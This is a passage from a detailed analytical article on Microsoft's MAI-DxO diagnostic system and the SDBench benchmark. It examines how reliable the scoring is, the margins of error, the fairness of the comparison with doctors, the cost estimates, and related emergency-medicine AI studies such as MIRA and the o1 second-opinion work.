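The lower figure for MAI-DxO probably reflects how kappa corrects for chance agreement, rather than a Judge that was less reliable when marking its answers. Suppose two markers agree on 95% of answers. If each accepts 90% of the answers, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.72. If each accepts only 20%, with the same 95% agreement, chance agreement falls to 68% and kappa rises to 0.84. MAI-DxO was right on most of its cases and the doctors were wrong on most of theirs, so one would expect a difference of about this size.

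The check covered only 112 answers, so the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 10%. The physicians also worked for the company whose system they were marking. The Judge and MAI-DxO both ran on o3, and a model might favor answers that resemble its own. There is little sign of this, since the Judge was usually stricter than the physicians when they disagreed.

The available accounts do not report whether physicians repeated this check on the emergency cases, or which model served as the Judge. The agreement might be lower, because the recorded diagnoses of emergency patients are often less clear-cut than those in a journal. But errors by the Judge are unlikely to explain the whole gap between MAI-DxO's 80% and the doctors' 47%. Even if wrongly accepted answers had added 10 points to MAI-DxO's score, and the Judge had marked every doctor correctly, MAI-DxO would still be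 more than 20 points ahead.

Even a reliable mark for the final answer does not measure how the participant reached it. Ruhrberg Estévez, Kather and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that benchmarks should assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. SDBench measures resources by estimating the cost of the tests a participant orders, but its 1-to-5 scale does not measure reasoning or safety. In the fictional case, a participant who ordered the CT scan in the last of ten rounds would get the same 5 as one who ordered it at once.

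### What a typed visit leaves out

Before asking anything, an emergency doctor can see whether a patient is pale, sweating, confused or too breathless to finish a sentence, and might notice a swollen calf without looking for it. In SDBench, participants learn about such signs only if they think to ask. This probably hampers the doctors more than MAI-DxO, because doctors normally rely on what they see and feel.

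The Gatekeeper also answers in medical language. In the printed transcript, it reports "orthopnea requiring three pillows," meaning that the woman gets breathless lying flat and has to sleep propped up. A real patient might say only that she has been sleeping badly, and a doctor would have to work out why. Nori and colleagues deliberately used the Gatekeeper as a source of facts about the patient, so the test doesn't measure how well a doctor or an AI system talks with someone who is frightened, vague or forgetful.

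Participants receive images and waveforms as written descriptions. When the Gatekeeper reports clots on a CT scan, someone has already found them. This matters a great deal for ECGs, which emergency doctors often have to read themselves within minutes of a patient's arrival. Microsoft could add real ECG recordings to a later version, since *MIMIC-IV-ECG-Ext-ICD* links recordings from MIMIC patients to their emergency department and hospital diagnoses. Nori and colleagues suggested in 2025 that adding images could make diagnoses more accurate.

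The simulation doesn't model the passage of time, so results that take days in a hospital arrive at once, and the patient doesn't get worse while the participant thinks. A real emergency doctor has to decide with the results that are ready, often while looking after several other patients. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that a practical system would have to consider waiting times, the risks and discomfort of each test, and whether the hospital can perform it.

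*MDS-ED* (2024), a benchmark built from the same hospital's records, tests predictions of diagnoses and deterioration in emergency patients using only data from the first 1.5 hours after arrival. A similar limit in SDBench would show how well MAI-DxO does with the evidence an emergency doctor has early in a visit. It would also leave the Gatekeeper with fewer real results, so the Gatekeeper would have to generate more made-up results or report that they were missing.

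The largest omission is treatment. Participants in SDBench can ask questions, order tests and make a diagnosis, but they can't treat the patient. Emergency doctors often start treatment before they know the diagnosis, and the patient's response can help them find it. If an unconscious man wakes up after an injection of naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids, he had probably overdosed on them. If a woman's wheezing eases after she uses an inhaler, asthma becomes more likely.

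Early treatment can also matter more than an exact diagnosis. In the fictional case, a doctor who strongly suspected a clot might give the woman oxygen and a blood thinner before the scan, because waiting could be dangerous. Participants in SDBench can't choose to treat her early, and the Judge can't credit them for it. As EconoTimes pointed out, the simulations did not establish the quality of treatment or how patients would fare in real care.

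## How often MAI-DxO and the doctors found the diagnosis

MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80.3% of the emergency cases and doctors 46.8%, according to ummid.com's report of the *Science* paper's figures. That is 261 of the 325 cases for MAI-DxO and, if the doctors gave one answer per case, 152 for them.

MAI-DxO was right in 80.3% of cases and the doctors in 46.8%, a gap of 33.5 percentage points. IT之家 reported that Microsoft announced the result as 1.7 times the doctors' accuracy. The difference looks bigger when comparing error rates. The doctors were wrong in 53.2% of cases and MAI-DxO in 19.7%, so the doctors were wrong 2.7 times as often. The accuracy ratio could not have exceeded 2.1, because that is what a perfect system would have achieved.

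MAI-DxO got 64 cases wrong, and the available accounts do not report how many of those the doctors solved. If they solved none, a doctor who overruled MAI-DxO could only have lowered its score. If they solved all 64, at least one of the two had the right answer in every case, though a doctor and MAI-DxO would still have had to agree on which answer was right. If the doctors did as well on those 64 cases as on the others, they solved about 30. A hospital would want to know the actual number before using the software for second opinions.

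### Who the doctors were

The doctors came mainly from general practice and general internal medicine, and each worked alone, according to 字母榜, whose description covers both sets of cases. The available accounts do not report how many doctors worked on the emergency cases, how much experience they had, whether any were emergency physicians, or how many of the 325 cases they attempted.

The doctors' score of 46.8% is weak evidence that they attempted all 325 cases, since 152 correct answers out of 325 is 46.8%. The score can't come from one answer to each of 56 cases, the number of NEJM cases that doctors attempted in 2025, because 26 correct answers would be 46.4% and 27 would be 48.2%. But it could come from several doctors' answers to each of a small number of cases. The match with 325 could also be a coincidence, because about a third of all percentages with one decimal place match some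 whole number out of 325.

It is also not certain that the doctors could look things up. Microsoft gave separate open-book and closed-book scores for the NEJM cases, but EconoTimes and 字母榜 both reported a single score for the emergency cases without saying whether it was open-book. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI and is one of the paper's authors, implied in a statement that these doctors had reference works too. This is probably right, since Microsoft used the open-book doctors for its main comparison on the NEJM cases.

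The doctors' 46.8% is probably an open-book score, which would mean they missed more than half of the diagnoses even with reference works. Reference works raised their NEJM score by about 14 points. If 46.8% is instead a closed-book score, the same gain on the emergency cases would have brought the doctors to about 61% and cut MAI-DxO's lead from 33.5 points to about 19. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because doctors need to look up common diseases less often than rare ones.

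### How precise the scores are

A different sample of 325 patients would have produced slightly different scores. The usual measure of this uncertainty, the 95% margin of error, is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of cases. For MAI-DxO, which scored 80.3%, that is 1.96 × √(0.803 × 0.197 ÷ 325), or about 4.3 points, so its accuracy on similar cases is likely between 76% and 85%.

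The margin of error for the doctors depends on how many of the emergency cases they attempted, which is unknown. The table shows the margin for all 325 cases and, only as an illustration, for 56.

| Cases attempted by doctors | Margin on the doctors' 46.8% | Likely range of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 325 | 5.4 points | 27 to 40 points |
| 56 (illustration) | 13 points | 20 to 47 points |

These margins are calculated as if all answers were independent, but answers from the same doctor are related because a strong diagnostician tends to do better across cases than a weak one. Sixteen answers from one doctor therefore contain less information than one answer from each of 16 doctors. The best doctor in 2025 scored about twice the average, so differences between doctors may be large.

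If 20 doctors split the 325 emergency cases, about 16 each, and differences between doctors accounted for 5% of the variation in their answers, the usual correction would multiply the margin of error by √(1 + (16 − 1) × 0.05), or about 1.3. That would widen it from 5.4 points to a little over 7. Fewer doctors or larger differences between them would widen it further. But chance alone could explain a gap of 33.5 points only with an extreme combination of few cases and very uneven doctors.

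Running MAI-DxO again on the same cases would probably do little to reduce the uncertainty about its score. Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, repeatedly gave an older Anthropic model the same 20 multiple-choice cases from the NEJM. The model answered nine correctly every time, ten wrongly every time, and one with mixed results. MAI-DxO may be less consistent, because a simulated visit with many rounds leaves more room for chance than a multiple-choice question does. Testing it on new patients would still be more informative than rerunning the same cases.

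A margin of error also accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for wrong reference diagnoses or any differences between patients at one Boston teaching hospital and those elsewhere.

### Why the gap was smaller than on the NEJM cases

MAI-DxO led the open-book doctors by about 47 points on the NEJM cases and by 33.5 on the emergency cases. The lead shrank mostly because the doctors scored about 11 points higher on the emergency cases, but MAI-DxO also scored about three points lower.

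Some of this could be chance. The margin of error on the difference between MAI-DxO's two scores is about six points, so its true change could be anywhere from a nine-point drop to a three-point gain. That range includes no change, but not a gain as large as the doctors' 11 points.

The doctors' gain on the emergency cases might be due to chance, depending on how many cases they attempted. If they attempted every case in both sets, the margin of error is about eight points, and they almost certainly found the emergency cases easier. If they attempted only 56 in each set, the margin of error is about 18 points, and the two sets might have been equally hard for them.

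MAI-DxO's scores on the emergency and NEJM cases may not be strictly comparable either. 字母榜 reported that MAI-DxO scored 80.9% on the NEJM cases with a spending limit and 83.2% without one. It is unclear from the available accounts which version produced the emergency score. If it was the one with a limit, MAI-DxO did almost equally well on both sets of cases.

If the doctors' gain is real, the simplest explanation is that they were more familiar with the diseases in the emergency department cases. General practitioners and internists often see pneumonia, heart failure and kidney infections, but many of them will never see most of the diseases in the NEJM cases. A language model's training data covers both rare and common diseases, so switching to common ones helps it less. This would explain why the doctors improved much more than MAI-DxO.

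But familiarity doesn't fully explain why MAI-DxO didn't improve at all. In Litwin and Parente's study, the model did better on the cases that more of the journal's readers had solved, which suggests that some of the same things make cases hard for people and language models. Their model got only about half of the cases right, though, so it had more room to improve than MAI-DxO. All 20 cases also came from the same journal, and cases from hospital records may be difficult in other ways.

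Wrong reference diagnoses are one such difficulty. If a wrong reference always causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, true accuracy is the score divided by the share of references that are right. With 10% of the references wrong, MAI-DxO's true accuracy would be 89% and the doctors' 52%, a gap of 37 points. At most 19.7% of the references could be wrong, because MAI-DxO would then have been right every time. The doctors would have been right 58% of the time, and the gap would be 42 points, still less than the 47 points on the NEJM cases. On this assumption, wrong references could explain MAI-DxO's failure to improve, but not the whole reduction in the gap.

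Memorization could have had the opposite effect by inflating MAI-DxO's NEJM score. It would have had to add about 14 points to that score to explain the smaller gap on its own. The 2025 check on newer cases makes such a large effect doubtful, but that check used o3, and the available accounts include no similar check for GPT-5.

MAI-DxO might also suspect rare diseases too readily. Microsoft developed it on the NEJM cases, where the obvious first guess is often wrong, so a simulated doctor who argues against it is especially useful. In an ordinary case of pneumonia, that simulated doctor could persuade the panel to abandon the right answer. If this happened often, many of MAI-DxO's 64 wrong answers would be rarer diseases than the reference diagnoses. Specialists reading the same files would often agree with MAI-DxO if the problem was instead poor reference diagnoses.

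Several of these possibilities may be true at once, and the overall scores don't show which. An outside team with access to the records could use the code that Nori and colleagues have released to produce case-by-case results, which could show this.

### How much the panel added

MAI-DxO's score reflects both the underlying model's ability and whatever the simulated panel adds. Separating the two requires the same model's score without the panel, which the available accounts don't report for the emergency cases. They also don't report how GPT-5.5 or models from other companies did on those cases.

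字母榜 reported that the panel added 4.3 points to GPT-5's score on the NEJM cases. That is only about a tenth of MAI-DxO's lead over the open-book doctors. In the comment *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, Yesil (2026), a doctor who specializes in clinical biochemistry, also attributed the system's performance largely to the underlying models.

The same is probably true of the emergency cases. On the NEJM cases, the panel eliminated about a fifth of GPT-5's errors. If it did the same here, GPT-5 alone would have scored about 75%, more than 28 points above the doctors' 46.8%. Even if the panel added about 15 points, as it did with GPT-5.5 on the NEJM cases, GPT-5 alone would have scored about 65%, still well above the doctors.

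The panel might matter less for emergency patients because a single test often settles the diagnosis, such as a scan that shows appendicitis. If the model orders the right scan, the panel has no wrong first impression to correct. But many people admitted to a hospital have several illnesses at once, and a panel could help work out which illness explains the new symptoms.

Even with the missing score, a benefit of this size would be hard to measure. A gain of 4.3 points on 325 cases is only 14 more correct diagnoses, after subtracting any cases the panel made worse. If the panel corrected 20 of the model's answers and spoiled 6, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time with a panel that made no real difference. If it corrected 40 and spoiled 26, the net gain would be the same, but such a split would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Researchers therefore need to know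 how many answers changed in each direction, as well as the two totals.

In a fair test of the panel, the single model would also get an equally careful prompt and as much time to reason. Otherwise, a gain might come mostly from the extra reasoning rather than the five roles. This matters to a hospital choosing between MAI-DxO and an ordinary language model. The hospital would also need to consider the cost of tests, which one of the panel's roles exists to hold down.

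### Whether the comparison was fair to doctors

The absence of specialists matters less for the emergency cases than for the NEJM cases, where it seriously weakened the comparison. General internists care for many of the patients that US hospitals admit, and if the emergency cases reflect the usual mix of admissions, most involve diseases that these doctors treat regularly. A lack of specialist knowledge is therefore less likely to explain their low score.

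The choice of doctors still matters, because "generalist" covers very different jobs. A hospital internist evaluates acutely ill patients every day, while a family doctor in an office sees them less often and usually sends them to the emergency department. Emergency physicians would be the most obvious doctors to test, but none appear in any of the accounts.

But emergency physicians might not have scored much higher. Their main task is to keep patients alive, identify urgent problems and decide whom to admit. They can do this well and leave the exact diagnosis to the doctors on the ward. If Microsoft took its reference diagnoses from the end of the hospital stay, it scored doctors against diagnoses that an emergency visit often doesn't produce.

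The 46.8% also doesn't measure the accuracy of the doctors who treated these patients. The test uses their conclusions as the reference diagnoses, so it counts them as right in all 325 cases and can't show that MAI-DxO is better than they were. Unlike the doctors in the test, they could examine the patient, consult colleagues and wait for results, often for days.

The doctors in the test had to work through a text interface that was probably new to them, while MAI-DxO uses language models, which are built to exchange text. Doctors can also get tired or bored, unlike MAI-DxO. On the 15th simulated case of the day, a doctor may settle for a reasonable guess, even though they would have strong reasons to keep investigating if the patient were real. The available accounts don't include how long the doctors spent on each emergency case.

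Researchers could measure the effect of the interface by giving a second group of doctors the complete files. If those doctors scored 75%, most of the errors in the original test would have come from failing to get the necessary information, whereas if they scored 50%, the main problem would be interpreting it. Researchers could also add practice cases and check whether scores rose over the first few, which would be a sign that the doctors were still learning to use the system.

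The level of detail in the answers may also have affected the scores. Doctors often write short diagnoses, such as "pneumonia," while language models tend to add the cause, location and complications. The Judge may give an answer that is too general a 3, which counts as wrong. Publishing how many answers received each mark would settle this. If a fifth of the doctors' answers had received a 3, for example, counting those as correct would have raised their score to about 67%. MAI-DxO's score might have risen too, but by at most 19.7 points, because only 19.7% of its answers were marked wrong.

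A group of doctors might do much better than one. If three doctors each had an independent 46.8% chance of finding the diagnosis, at least one of them would find it 85% of the time (1 − 0.532³). Real groups would not reach that figure, because doctors tend to miss the same difficult cases and the group must also recognize which member is right. Even part of that improvement would bring a group much closer to MAI-DxO. To match it, a group would need to solve 109 of the 173 cases that single doctors missed (63%).

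There is also no comparison with doctors who use AI. Reuters described the doctors in the NEJM comparison as using "textbooks and the internet," which leaves it unclear whether they could consult a chatbot. If they couldn't, the test does not represent the growing number of doctors who consult one at work. It also does not show whether a doctor with GPT-5 would do better than MAI-DxO alone, or worse because they rejected correct suggestions.

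Yesil makes the broader criticism that simulated files lack the noise and missing data of real hospital work. He was writing about the NEJM cases, whereas the emergency cases come from ordinary hospital records, which partly addresses his criticism. But the Gatekeeper invented results, so neither the doctors nor MAI-DxO had to cope with missing information as they would in a hospital.

Microsoft's researchers concede that their results do not show that MAI-DxO is better than specialists, teams or doctors in real practice. The evidence supports well the narrower finding that, on records of patients sick enough to be admitted, MAI-DxO named the recorded diagnosis far more often than generalists working alone at a keyboard. Fairer conditions would probably raise the doctors' score, but a lone generalist would need to gain more than 33 points to catch up, over twice the gain from reference works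 on the NEJM cases.

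## How many questions and tests were used, and what they would cost

Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that MAI-DxO was cheaper than the doctors on the emergency cases and used fewer tests. International Business Times UK reported lower estimated testing costs on both the NEJM and the emergency cases. But the available accounts do not include the cost per emergency case or the number of tests ordered, for either MAI-DxO or the doctors.

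The published dollar figures appear to cover only the NEJM cases. On those cases, MAI-DxO's questions and tests cost less than half as much as the doctors' when it had a spending limit, but about 15% more when it had none.

### How SDBench prices a visit

Nori and colleagues score each case on cost as well as accuracy. The cost is a fixed charge for the visit plus the price of every test the participant ordered. The fixed charge, $300 in the 2025 preprint, covers questions and the physical examination. A language model translates each test order into a standard billing code, and the software looks up its price in a large US health system's price list. If the list has no match, a language model estimates the price.

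In the fictional case of the woman with clots in her lungs, suppose the list gives $1,800 for the CT scan, $150 for the ECG and $50 for the troponin test. With the $300 visit, her diagnosis costs $2,300, whether the participant asks her five questions or 50.

Few people pay a US hospital's listed prices. Private insurers negotiate discounts, the public programs Medicare and Medicaid set their own rates, and many hospitals reduce the bills of uninsured patients. The hospital itself usually spends even less on one more scan, because it has already bought the scanner and hired the staff.

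Listed prices make the dollar amounts too high, and because discounts vary from test to test, they can also distort MAI-DxO's cost relative to the doctors'. For example, twenty blood tests listed at $90 each have the same total listed price as the $1,800 scan. If an insurer pays a third of the listed price for scans and a tenth for blood tests, the scan costs $600 and the blood tests cost $180 in total. SDBench would not count the money saved by a participant who prefers blood tests to scans.

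SDBench's cost estimates also leave out treatment, hospital stays, and the follow-up of harmless spots that a scan happens to reveal. The hospital admitted every patient in the emergency cases, and a hospital stay often costs far more than the tests. Finding the diagnosis a day sooner could therefore save more money than skipping a scan, but SDBench doesn't count that saving.

Outside researchers could check how much the price list matters. The project page describes costing as a separate step after the evaluation, so they could apply Medicare's rates to finished visits and see whether MAI-DxO was still cheaper. They could not see how it would have behaved under those rates, since different prices might have led the panel to choose different tests.

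### Where "a half to a third" comes from

Press reports repeated a claim that MAI-DxO cut costs to a half or a third, but they disagreed about what it was cheaper than. 박 compared it with "existing systems," and IT之家 compared it with doctors. Neither specified which cases the claim covered. EconoTimes attributed a cost "less than half that of comparison systems" to a cost-optimized version of MAI-DxO that scored 81% on the NEJM cases.

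The most detailed figures come from an October 2026 article on the Spanish-language technology site WWWhatsnew. Its dollar amounts have no second source, but its scores of 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for doctors match those *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* quoted from the *Science* paper. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

| NEJM cases | Accuracy | Estimated cost per case | Compared with doctors' cost | Cost per correct diagnosis |
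|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, no spending limit | 83.2% | $5,431 | 115% | about $6,500 |
| MAI-DxO, with a spending limit | 80.9% | $2,241 | 47% | about $2,800 |
| MAI-DxO, cheapest reported setting | 79.6% | $1,303 | 28% | about $1,600 |
| Open-book doctors | 36.1% | $4,725 | 100% | about $13,100 |

EconoTimes almost certainly reported on the version that scored 80.9%. That version cost just under half as much as the doctors, and the cheapest setting cost a little less than a third as much. IT之家's comparison with doctors therefore fits the figures if it refers to the NEJM cases and a version with limited spending.

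박's wording could also be accurate. In the 2025 preprint, OpenAI's o3 cost $7,850 per case without the panel. MAI-DxO, using the same model with a spending limit, cost less than a third of that, at $2,396. If GPT-5 alone also had high costs, MAI-DxO could have been much cheaper than both doctors and an ordinary language model.

Neither reading of the claim gives a cost for the emergency cases. The claim also does not apply to the 83% in the headlines, because MAI-DxO reached that score only with work-ups that cost more than the doctors' did. Reuters reported that work-ups designed by MAI-DxO cost less than those designed by doctors, without mentioning this exception.

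### What the extra spending bought

Removing the spending limit raised MAI-DxO's NEJM score by 2.3 points, or seven more correct diagnoses out of 304. It also added $3,190 to the average cost of a case, or about $970,000 across all 304 cases. Each additional correct diagnosis therefore cost nearly $139,000 at listed prices.

That price might be worth paying to diagnose a fatal illness that doctors can cure if they find it in time, but not one that has no treatment or would soon have become obvious anyway. An improvement of seven cases could also be due to chance, in which case the extra spending achieved nothing. A hospital choosing between these versions would have good reason to start with the limited one.

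The limit makes the panel consider prices before it commits to a test. In the version the preprint describes, the software estimated the cost of the tests the panel proposed, and the panel could then cancel some of them. This goes further than having one of the simulated doctors argue for cheaper tests, which MAI-DxO does even without a limit.

The size of the saving also depends on which doctors are used for comparison. In 2025, closed-book doctors spent an average of $2,963 per case, while the open-book doctors of 2026 spent $4,725. Reference works may have prompted the newer group to order more tests, or Microsoft may have changed the prices or the cases. Spending $2,241 would save more than half compared with the 2026 doctors, but about a quarter compared with the 2025 doctors.

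Cost per case is a poor measure on its own, because a participant who guesses after one blood test spends little but is usually wrong. The doctors on the NEJM cases spent more than twice as much as the limited version of MAI-DxO and solved fewer than half as many cases, so low spending clearly doesn't explain their low score. Cost per correct diagnosis partly corrects for early guesses, but it leaves out the later visits and tests when a real patient comes back after a wrong diagnosis.

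Harsha Nori, one of the paper's authors, told Reuters that the researchers were measuring "how judiciously and carefully" the system works through a diagnosis. Price measures only part of this. An emergency doctor can be right to order a scan to rule out an unlikely burst artery, even if the scan comes back normal. SDBench would count that scan as an expense with no benefit.

### Why the emergency savings may be smaller

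MAI-DxO's savings on the NEJM cases may not carry over to emergency patients. In a hard case, a doctor has many chances to spend money on the wrong diagnosis, such as by ordering a series of scans and biopsies for a cancer the patient doesn't have. A chest X-ray and a few blood tests are often enough to diagnose an ordinary pneumonia, so there is less waste for MAI-DxO to avoid.

Many of those tests are also routine. In a lot of emergency departments, nurses take blood and record an ECG for patients with certain complaints before a doctor has seen them. Software that recommends skipping the blood count saves nothing if the sample is already in the laboratory.

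Suleyman's statements that MAI-DxO was cheaper and that it used fewer tests also need separate figures. One MRI can cost more than a dozen blood tests, so a participant can order fewer tests and still spend more. A table of the scans, blood tests and biopsies each side ordered would show whether MAI-DxO avoided expensive tests or only minor ones. A cost comparison limited to cases that both MAI-DxO and the doctors solved would also help, because it would exclude any money the doctors spent on cases they did not solve.

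How impressive any saving is also depends on which version of MAI-DxO Microsoft used for the emergency cases. Lower costs would be expected from a version with a spending limit, but more impressive from the version without one, because that version cost more than the doctors on the NEJM cases.

### Questions before tests

MAI-DxO asked an average of 25.5 questions before ordering its first test, compared with 5.6 for the doctors, according to WWWhatsnew. The available accounts do not specify whether these averages cover the NEJM cases, the emergency cases or both.

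Asking questions before ordering tests makes medical sense, because a question about recent travel or a new medicine can rule out several diseases at once with no risk to the patient. SDBench's prices also favor this approach. The visit charge is fixed, so the 25th question is free, while even a cheap blood test adds to the bill. A system that tries to hold down costs under these rules should ask nearly every question it can before it orders any tests.

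Asking many questions may also look more useful than it is, because the Gatekeeper's invented answers tend to support the recorded diagnosis, while real patients often say they don't remember.

Typing questions into a simulation also takes far less effort than asking them in a crowded department. If each question and answer took 20 seconds, MAI-DxO's 25.5 questions would take eight and a half minutes, and the doctors' 5.6 would take just under two. Over a shift of 20 patients, the difference would add up to more than two hours.

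If an hour of a doctor's time costs $200, the extra questions add only about $22 per patient. They would pay for themselves if they spared one patient in 27 a scan that actually costs $600. Finding the time is harder, because an emergency department can't easily add two hours to a doctor's shift, and other patients wait longer while the doctor asks the questions.

Software could ask the questions instead. Many emergency patients spend an hour or more in a waiting room, where they could answer 25 questions on a tablet without taking up staff time. Reuters reported that Microsoft's researchers will next test how well MAI-DxO triages patients in waiting rooms. But people who are confused, struggling to breathe or in severe pain can't complete a long interview, and they are often the ones who most need a quick diagnosis. Some of the answers SDBench provides, such as whether the abdomen is tender,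 also require someone to examine the patient.

Ordering tests one after another can cause longer delays than asking questions. If a laboratory takes an hour to return each set of results, a doctor who orders three blood tests together has all the results in an hour, while a participant who orders the cheapest first, and the others only if they are still necessary, may wait three hours. Ordering the tests separately costs less in SDBench, which counts unneeded tests as waste. In a hospital, it could keep a sick person waiting and a bed occupied, so emergency doctors often order several tests at once.

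The delay doesn't always favor the doctors' approach, though. If early questions make a CT scan unnecessary, the patient avoids waiting for the scanner and a radiologist's report. If SDBench recorded how long each test takes, it could measure both effects. Researchers could then compare how quickly participants reached the right diagnosis, as well as how much they spent.

### A study in which language models cost more

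By contrast, Cheng (2026) reported in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that, across 200 cases, language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended.

The study that Cheng summarized counted referrals, while SDBench counts only the visit and the tests. Sending someone to a cardiologist can lead to a new consultation fee and further tests. A model that adds "see a specialist" to its advice as a precaution would look expensive in the 200 cases, but that advice would cost nothing in SDBench because participants can't refer anyone.

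A more important difference may be whether anything restrains the model's spending. In Microsoft's 2025 results, o3 without the panel spent 2.6 times as much as the doctors, close to the 3.2 times in the 200 cases. With the panel and a spending limit, o3 spent about a fifth less than the doctors and was slightly more accurate than it was alone. If the models in the 200 cases had no comparable restraint, the two studies' results are largely consistent.

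The format may also have contributed. A model that has to recommend everything in one answer can't use the first result to choose the next test, so it has to list tests for every disease that seems possible. In a sequential visit, an early result can make most of those tests unnecessary.

The 200-case result gives hospitals reason not to assume that just any language model will save money. MAI-DxO's low costs on the NEJM cases came from versions designed to limit spending, and removing the limit made it more expensive than the doctors. A doctor who asks an ordinary chatbot what to order for a patient with chest pain may get a long list of reasonable tests, with no indication of which could wait.

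## How other studies of AI in emergency departments compare

In other studies that used the records of past emergency patients, recent language models have also outscored doctors, though by less than the 33.5 points in Microsoft's test. In trials at working emergency departments in Israel and the Netherlands, AI tools performed well but made little measurable difference to patients' care.

### Second opinions on 76 real charts

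The study most like Microsoft's used patients from the same hospital. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's o1 model could give better second opinions than doctors. They randomly chose 80 patients from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess who had gone from the emergency department to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. The preprint covers 79 of them, and the version published in *Science* in April 2026 covers 76.

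In this study, o1 and two internal medicine doctors read the same extracts from each patient's chart and did not have to ask for information. They listed up to five possible diagnoses at each of three stages. At triage, they had the nurse's notes, the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and a presumptive diagnosis. After the emergency doctor's evaluation, they had the history, examination, laboratory results, scan reports and the doctor's reasoning. At admission, they had the notes of the team that took over the patient's care.

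Two other senior doctors determined the correct diagnosis for each patient. They separately read the whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled disagreements in person. Their diagnosis is probably a better reference than a billing code, because a later visit can show that the first diagnosis was wrong.

The same two doctors marked the lists from 0 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. Brodeur and colleagues first put all the lists into the same format, to hide whether a person or a model had written them. For more than 80% of the lists, the two doctors answered that they couldn't tell.

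In the published version, o1's list at triage included the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Those percentages correspond to 51, 42 and 38 of the 76 cases.

o1's lead over the better doctor was therefore only nine cases, which could be due to chance. Suppose o1 solved 15 cases that this doctor missed, and the doctor solved 6 that o1 missed. Two equally good diagnosticians would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 13-case lead over the other doctor.

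Hoodline (2026) reported that the gap shrank as more chart data became available. In the preprint, o1 led the better doctor by about 11 points at triage, 9 after the emergency doctor's evaluation and 4 at admission. The doctors may have needed more information than o1 to reach the same diagnosis. But the later notes also contained the treating doctors' own assessments, and anyone who copied those would usually have been right. The triage scores are therefore the fairest comparison, although the nurse's presumptive diagnosis may have helped a little.

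Brodeur and colleagues called the emergency experiment a proof of concept because an exact diagnosis is often not an emergency doctor's main concern. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Peter Brodeur warned that a model could name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that might harm the patient. The emergency experiment could not detect this because o1 only read the results of tests that doctors had already ordered. SDBench can partly detect it because it adds up the cost of every test.

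### Simulated workups before and after 2024

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, by Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, found in 2024 that language models still did worse than doctors on simulated emergency cases. The 2,400 cases came from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database linked to the one Microsoft used. Every patient had one of four abdominal conditions: appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or an inflamed gallbladder. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the hospital's record.

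One study tested models built on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They were significantly less accurate than doctors, even when they received all the relevant information at once. They did worse still when they had to request examinations, blood tests and scans themselves. They also often failed to follow instructions, and the order in which they received information could change their diagnosis.

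Two years later, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) reported much better results with a newer system, MIRA, in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. MIRA works inside a simulated electronic health record. It questions a patient played by a language model, orders tests, reads the results and makes a diagnosis. It can also prescribe medicines, schedule surgery and admit the patient, none of which is possible in SDBench.

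The researchers ran MIRA on 574 cases from MIMIC-IV. Each patient had one of eight conditions: the four in the 2024 study, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, a blood clot in the lung or pancreatic cancer. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's discharge codes in 88.9% of cases. Its accuracy ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 77.6% for urinary tract infections and 72.4% for pneumonia.

The variation probably reflects how reliable the diagnosis codes are as well as MIRA's ability. A surgeon who removes an inflamed appendix can see that the diagnosis was right, while doctors often diagnose pneumonia without confirming it. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that the records can leave out part of what doctors knew at the time, so scoring against a single recorded diagnosis may misrepresent accuracy.

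They also compared MIRA with doctors on 311 of the cases. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, four board-certified physicians 78.1%, and a group of four trainees and two board-certified physicians 71.1%. MIRA's lead over the four board-certified physicians is 30 cases, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The small range of diseases may have helped the doctors. If the four board-certified physicians split the 311 cases evenly, each saw about 78, or roughly ten patients for each disease. An attentive doctor could have noticed halfway through that the same few diagnoses kept coming up. But Ferber and colleagues chose the mixed group to resemble the staff of a German emergency department, and doctors used to German records may have been slower with American ones.

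The simulated patient in this study also differed from Microsoft's Gatekeeper because it answered only from the history doctors had written down, while the Gatekeeper could invent missing information. When Ferber and colleagues rephrased 622 questions, the patient gave consistent answers 99.4% of the time, and it never revealed the diagnosis in 933 conversations. Keeping to the record avoids made-up evidence, but missing information can then hint at what the real doctors thought unimportant, which is why Microsoft's researchers allowed invented answers.

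Such gaps in the record are probably common. On average, the real patients had one or two scans, one microbiology test and about 36 blood measurements. A participant will mostly get real results for the usual blood tests, but usually not for a third scan. If Microsoft's emergency cases have similar records, the Gatekeeper probably invented scan results more often than blood results.

Ferber and colleagues list MAI-DxO among earlier systems that were not tested on clinical actions. They report that MIRA prescribed safely, followed treatment guidelines and had high recall on admissions, so it rarely sent home someone who needed to be admitted. High recall alone doesn't show that its admission decisions were good, because a system that admitted everyone would have perfect recall. Their study, like Microsoft's test, lacks evidence about patients who could safely have gone home.

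The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, agreed that MIRA had clearly improved diagnostic accuracy, but called the group of four board-certified physicians very small. He also objected that the cases were clean and complete, whereas doctors usually work with partial and conflicting information. Both criticisms could apply to Microsoft's emergency set, because the number of doctors is unknown and the discharge summaries are tidy.

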